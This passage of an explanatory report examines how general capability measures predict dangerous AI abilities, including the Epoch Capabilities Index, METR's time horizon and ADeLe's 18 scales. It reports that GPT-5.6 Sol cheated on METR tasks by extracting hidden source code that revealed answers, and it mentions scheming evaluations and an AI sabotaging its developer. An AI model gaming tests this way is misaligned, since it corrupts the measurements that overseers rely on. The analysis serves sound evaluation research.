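| All four | 35 | 45 | 55 | 45 |

Suppose we know only each model's average score and each test's average. Maths scores are typically 10 points below a model's average and general knowledge scores 10 points above it. Model B averages 40, so we would predict 30, 40 and 50. It actually scored 24, 49 and 47. Across the whole table, the squared errors of these predictions add up to 324. If we instead guessed each test's average for every model, they would add up to 1,824. A model's average therefore accounts for 82% of the differences between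 models (1 − 324/1,824). Part of this is automatic because each test contributes to the average. Even with three unrelated tests, the average would account for about a third of the differences.

Real scores show a similar pattern. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that explain the most variation. One combination, which drew on all eight benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

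Ruan and colleagues then used these three factors to predict scores on other tasks. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results of weaker models and checked it on stronger ones. The predictions were accurate even for tasks such as unscrambling words, where earlier researchers had thought the ability appeared suddenly and unpredictably as models grew. They published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them against 20 newer models that September.

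Their result on agents is the most relevant to dangerous capabilities. They used ordinary benchmarks and the results of weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks, and the predictions were accurate. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because they tested the predictions on only two held-out models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, for one collection and on only GPT-4 for the other.

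The factors also depend on which models and tests go into the analysis. The ADeLe Team, which built a rival measure, points out that an ability that all current models have, or all lack, creates no differences between them, so this kind of analysis can't find it. It would therefore miss a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown.

### What a subtask test has to add

If general capability drives most scores, a subtask test can correlate strongly with a dangerous ability without measuring anything specific to it. Suppose evaluators want to predict how often models can take over a simulated network, and they have a measure of general capability and two subtask tests. In this example, which uses invented figures, general capability has a correlation of 0.8 with success, so it explains 64% of the variation (0.8²).

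| Subtask test | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with takeovers | Variation explained by the test alone | Variation explained by the test and general capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security quiz | 0.9 | 0.72 | 52% | 64% |
| Keeping a long plan on track | 0.5 | 0.60 | 36% | 69% |

The quiz is the better predictor by itself, but it adds nothing for an evaluator who already knows the models' general capability. Its correlation with takeovers is exactly what we would expect if the two had only general capability in common (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). The planning test is a worse predictor by itself but adds five percentage points. The share of variation that a test adds is

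added share = (r_tw − r_tg × r_gw)² / (1 − r_tg²)

where r_tw is the test's correlation with the whole task, r_tg is its correlation with general capability, and r_gw is the correlation between general capability and the whole task. For the planning test this gives (0.60 − 0.5 × 0.8)² / (1 − 0.5²), or about 0.05.

A subtask test is therefore useful as a predictor only if it improves on a forecast from general capability. Apollo's precursor tests, whose scores closely tracked general capability, may have been more like the quiz. The rank correlation of 0.83 between subtasks and whole tasks on Cybench is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the eight models differed widely in general ability.

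Evaluators rarely have enough models to check whether a test improves a forecast. They would need about 50 models for an 80% chance of detecting the planning test's contribution, and Apollo had 22. Even a test that adds nothing to a forecast can help explain why a model failed or prove that it has a dangerous skill.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models often take different benchmarks, so a plain average like the one in the invented table would be unfair to those that took the harder ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) corrects for this. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

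expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together from the models' results. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

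The table shows the expected scores on two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Benchmark | Slope | ECI of 140 | ECI of 150 | ECI of 174 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | about 91% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | over 99% |

The last column applies the formula to Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The ARC-AGI benchmark can hardly distinguish models at this level, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the index and uses it to forecast capabilities and detect sudden accelerations.

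The index is less reliable for specific abilities. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra's general score is 166 and Claude Fable 5.1's is 164, but Fable leads 167 to 164 on software engineering. The general index that Apollo used also predicted scheming poorly.

Forecasting a whole cyberattack this way would be hard, as results on the simulated network Zero Energy show. GPT-5.6 Sol, with an ECI of 162 in Lee's comparison, never took over the network, while GPT-6 Astra, four points higher, did so in 11 of 12 runs. For expected success to rise from 5% to 95% over four points, the slope would have to be about 1.5, seven times the slope for ARC-AGI. At that slope, overestimating the network's difficulty by four points could lower the predicted success rate from 95% to 5%.

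Published ECI values can change by a few points. Fable 5.1 had an ECI of 164 in Lee's comparison but 166 in Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October 2026. Epoch AI explains that new data can shift a model's score even when the model's own results have not changed.

Forecasters also need to know how difficult the dangerous task is. If every model scores zero on it, any sufficiently high difficulty fits the data equally well. Ruan and colleagues could sometimes use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict when an ability would improve sharply, but they still needed those above-chance scores.

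Epoch also publishes versions of the index for single fields, which show where a model departs from its general level. A subtask test should add this information. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34 to build a cyber version. But a field's index can also be too narrow. When Epoch AI assessed Claude Mythos Preview with about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most measured how well a model exploits a weakness, although an attacker first has to find one.

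### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is easier to interpret than an index value. To measure it, METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate at each task length.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, relayed METR's result for GPT-5, which was 2 hours 17 minutes. At a success rate of 80%, the horizon fell to 25 minutes. Which figure matters depends on the threat. An attacker who can retry freely may need only occasional success, while an AI system trying to sabotage its developer might be caught after one mistake.

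ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but about every 135 days in 2025.

By 2026 METR was running out of tasks long enough for the strongest models. It also detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

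Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, solving four properly, cheating on three and failing three. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 57% if the evaluators drop the attempts that involved cheating, and 40% if cheating counts as failure. Its horizon would be above 16 hours under the first two rules and below that under the third.

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, which suggests the two measures tracked much the same thing. If the relation still held, Claude Fable 5.2 would be nearly five doublings above GPT-5, with a horizon of about 64 hours. METR's tasks are too short to check this.

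It is also unclear how well a time horizon measured on software tasks applies to other work, such as hacking, for which AISI has its own measure.

### ADeLe's 18 scales

The ECI and the time horizon each summarize a model's ability in a single number. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) divide ability into parts again with ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", and report in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this improves prediction. They rate each test question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales.

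| Type of demand | Number of scales | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General abilities | 11 | Logical reasoning, understanding text, working out what other people think |
| Knowledge | 5 | Natural sciences, everyday life |
| Other sources of difficulty | 2 | How unusual the question is, how long it would take a person |

The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o rates each question by following written guidelines. In a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with those that five people had agreed on.
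2. The researchers run the model they want to assess on questions with known ratings. They used 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
3. They train a small program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model will answer correctly. The program also takes into account how easy the answer is to guess.
4. They apply this program to questions on which they have not yet tried the model.

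The same results give each model an ability profile. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher than that level. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If a question demands 4 in logical reasoning and a model has an ability of 2, the model will probably fail however much it knows about the subject.

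Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. They measured the accuracy of the program's predictions by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one the model gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table's averages give more weight to the stronger models. The last column shows the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates.

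| Questions to predict | AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Questions from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

A model's average score can't predict which questions it will get right, because it gives the same forecast for every question. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict success from the text of each question. It matched ADeLe on familiar tasks but did worse on unseen tasks (0.79) and much worse on unseen benchmarks.

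Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the predictions as about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is probably GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the share of correct predictions. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would be right 71% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

### How ADeLe differs from the old component tasks

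ADeLe estimates how much of each ability an ordinary question requires, so one question can provide evidence about several abilities. The model never has to perform a component separately, as it does when a parsing benchmark requires a parse tree. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, explains the reasoning. Suppose a simulated animal fails to fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. It may not understand that hidden objects still exist, it may have forgotten where the reward was, or it may be unable to get there. If it does well on other tasks that require memory and navigation, the first explanation is the most likely.

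ADeLe also makes few assumptions about how abilities combine. The pipeline and milestone calculations multiplied success rates, but ADeLe's program uses a model's results to learn which combinations of demands make it fail. Most importantly, Zhou and colleagues checked whether their scales predicted performance on other tasks, while designers of the old component tests usually assumed that theirs did.

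The ratings also show that benchmarks often fail to isolate the ability they are named after. One benchmark based on civil service exams is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but its questions also require considerable use of most of the other abilities.

This success doesn't prove that language models have 18 separate abilities, because Zhou and colleagues got comparable predictions from only six of the scales. The ADeLe Team writes that the initial choice of scales matters little as long as researchers check which ones predict well. Some of the predictive power also comes from a question's length and unusualness, which aren't abilities.

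ADeLe has not yet been shown to predict dangerous capabilities. Its benchmarks consist of text questions, and few require a long series of actions. Its accuracy on unseen benchmarks fell most for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, partly because it had too few questions that were hard for them. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that developers have since released much more powerful models and agents. A simulated cyberattack differs from these questions far more than one question benchmark differs from another, so an AUROC of 0.75 is probably optimistic for that case.

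### What general scores leave out

Even the best models remain uneven. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Claude Fable 5.2 nearly as good as human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks on a test of the research group's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning projects. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the two models at the top of the ECI still did not meet the standard Epoch expects of employees.

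A general score can also make a specialised model look harmless. Epoch AI warns that such a model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. For example, a model trained mainly on biological data might fail most mathematics and coding tests and still be useful to someone making a weapon. A rule that required safety tests only above a certain ECI would exempt it. Developers can also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which raises their scores without an equal gain in ability.

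Finally, a general score does not describe any particular harm. Anthropic's threshold for known biological weapons concerns how much a model helps people with basic technical training, and an ECI score alone does not show whether a model has reached it. To find the score that corresponds to the threshold, researchers would have to measure uplift for several models of different general ability and see where it becomes serious. The 2025 laboratory trial provides at most one of those measurements, because its participants used a mixture of models from the same period.
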